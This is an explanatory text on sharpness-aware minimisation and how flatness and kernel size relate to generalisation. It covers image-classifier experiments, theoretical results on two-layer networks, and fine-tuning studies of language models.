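In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, the kernel at x = 1 is Θ = a² + b². When the fit is nearly exact, SAM's weight change ε, of length ρ, moves the output at x = 1 by about ρ√Θ, so the loss at the worst point is about ½ρ²Θ. The settings a = 5, b = 0.2 and a = b = 1 both fit a target of 1, but with ρ = 0.05 this loss is 0.031 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. SAM shrinks the kernel by lowering this loss. Each step multiplies the difference a² − b² by roughly 1 − 2ηρ², so at a learning rate of η = 0.01 the difference halves in 10,000 to 15,000 steps.

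When a network fits many examples exactly under the squared loss, the largest rise in loss within radius ρ is about ½ρ² times the sharpness. If SAM searches for the worst point separately for each example, the average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. In this setting, SAM therefore penalises kernel magnitude, measured by the top eigenvalue or the trace depending on the batch size.

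In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) alone raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 55.6% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it raised a pretrained network's accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. Adding SAM to data augmentation gave smaller gains of 0.8 to 2.2 points.

Whether the resulting minima are flatter depends on the measure and the task. MacDonald and colleagues found that SAM consistently lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it doubled relative flatness on CIFAR-10, which means a sharper minimum, but slightly lowered the Fisher-Rao norm on Tiny ImageNet. They also varied the radius on CIFAR-10:

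| Radius ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 4,156 |

The smallest SAM radius gave a flatter minimum and slightly better accuracy, as intended. At a radius of 0.25, the network was the most accurate in the table, but it misclassified about 7% of its training images, and its relative flatness was 65 times that at 0.05. The jump again coincided with a loss of confidence on the training set.

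The last row shows that the choice of score also matters. At a radius of 0.5, the generalisation gap was only 1.6 points, the smallest in the table, because the network did almost as badly on its training images as on new ones. It would rank first by generalisation gap but last by test accuracy.

In 2023, Wen, Li and Ma proved that flatness alone cannot explain SAM's benefit. Their counterexample, as Vardhan and colleagues describe it, is a two-layer network with biases that learns a version of the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. Every input is 1 or −1, so each training example sits at a corner of a cube. A hidden unit with a bias can separate one corner from all the others, much like the units that memorise examples on a sphere. Some of the flattest possible fits memorise in this way and fail on new data. If SAM generalises on such a problem,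 something other than flatness must have led it to the right solution.

### How close to the flattest fit?

Theory gives stronger results for fits that are nearly as flat as possible than for fits in general. In the two-layer ReLU networks that Vardhan and colleagues studied, fits to n examples that ignore the relevant input directions have a trace about √n times the smallest possible, even when their weights are rescaled to minimise it. The smallest trace of any exact fit is of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so these bad fits have a trace of at least order √(dn).

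With 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, these levels are about 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee of good generalisation covers only fits near the lower level, and the theorems do not settle how well fits between the two levels generalise. Above the upper level, the trace does not show whether a network generalises well, because rescaling can raise the trace of any good network that high.

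The separation also depends on the activation function. If hidden units square their inputs, the fits that ignore the relevant directions have a trace about n^(2/3) times the minimum, or about 460 times for 10,000 examples.

Applying this to a measured network would require knowing the smallest trace that any fit to its data could have. Nobody has calculated this for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. Under cross-entropy the comparison is meaningless, because scaling up the logits of a classifier that gets every training example right can bring the trace arbitrarily close to zero.

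### Language models

Evidence about language models is more recent and mostly concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train an existing model on a particular task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is similar to the trace of the kernel. To estimate it, they drew a word fragment from the model's predictions, computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights, and averaged the squared length of this gradient over 64 samples. This trace equals the Hessian's when the model's probabilities are accurate.

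O'Neill and colleagues began with nine models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama, before any fine-tuning. An automated judge scored each model on four commercial tasks. The trace per weight had a rank correlation of −0.90 with these scores, so models with a smaller trace tended to do better. Test loss had a correlation of only −0.35 with the scores. But the trace also had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the number of weights, and larger models scored higher. After they removed the effect of size, the correlation between trace and score was about −0.15.

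They then varied the learning rate and batch size while keeping the model fixed, in 224 fine-tuning runs of two models with 8 billion weights each. More than two thirds of the runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and the rest used full fine-tuning. Within each combination of model and method, runs with lower test loss tended to score higher, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace predicted scores less well in all four combinations, and in one, runs with a larger trace tended to score higher.

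The evidence for flatness was stronger when O'Neill and colleagues compared runs with similar losses. In pairs whose losses differed by at most 0.01, the flatter run had the higher score 57% to 77% of the time. The 77% came from 17 of 22 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance. Any advantage of flatness within a task was therefore small, and the correlation over all runs had partly hidden it.

Flatness was more closely related to how well the models retained their general abilities. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts that checks whether a model follows general instructions. Across eight models fine-tuned with either Muon or AdamW (a variant of Adam), the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the IFEval score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. Muon gave the smaller trace and the higher score on all four tasks, but with only four pairs of models, some other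 difference between the optimisers could be responsible.

Among models with equal loss but different numbers of passes through the training data, those with a larger trace did somewhat worse on IFEval but better on the task they had trained for. One reading is that a sharper model has specialised more. The same sharpness value could then indicate better or worse performance, depending on which test the developer cares about.

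O'Neill and colleagues relate their result to a 2023 study by Liu and others, who found models with the same pre-training loss but different accuracy on later tasks, and attributed the higher accuracy to flatter minima. Changing the learning rate during fine-tuning is a different experiment, so the weak result within each task does not contradict Liu and others.

Other developers measure flatness by adding noise to the weights. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the average rise in loss under small Gaussian noise to help predict, from a short trial run, how well fine-tuning will go. For small noise this rise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The paper reports that smaller rises go with better generalisation. It uses this method instead of estimating the trace directly because direct estimates are unstable and take a lot of computation in large language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima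 for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) noted that researchers had barely studied how sharpness relates to generalisation in LoRA.

### Measurements of the kernel itself

Published comparisons of kernel size with test error are hard to find. The Fisher trace is a close substitute for kernel size, because the kernel and the Fisher matrix for the squared loss have essentially the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to division by the number of examples (*Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, 2019).

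For language models, the Fisher trace also depends on confidence, because it contains the same damping factor that flattens the loss of confident classifiers, which is p(1 − p) when there are two possible words. Part of the variation that O'Neill and colleagues measured may therefore come from differences in confidence. Their LoRA measurements also leave out most of the kernel, because they cover only the added matrices.

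*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) measured the kernel of image classifiers during training. The kernel's norm rose rapidly in the first few epochs and slowly after that, although weight decay kept the weights at a normal size. The kernel mostly grew in overall scale, while the pattern of similarities between inputs changed much less. These were ordinary training runs, so the kernel's growth did not indicate a problem.

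The most direct evidence comes from MacDonald and colleagues, who found that penalising the parameter Jacobian reduced the generalisation gap. But they changed the kernel deliberately, so their experiment does not show whether, among networks trained in the usual way, those with larger kernels generalise worse.

Researchers could test that with existing methods. For a network with one output, one gradient per training example is enough to compute Θ(x, x), and the average over the n examples is the kernel's trace divided by n. They could record this average for matched networks at equal training loss. It does not contain the factor p(1 − p), which complicates measurements of the Hessian under cross-entropy. The top eigenvalue takes more computation, but Saether and colleagues have tracked it in a small network.
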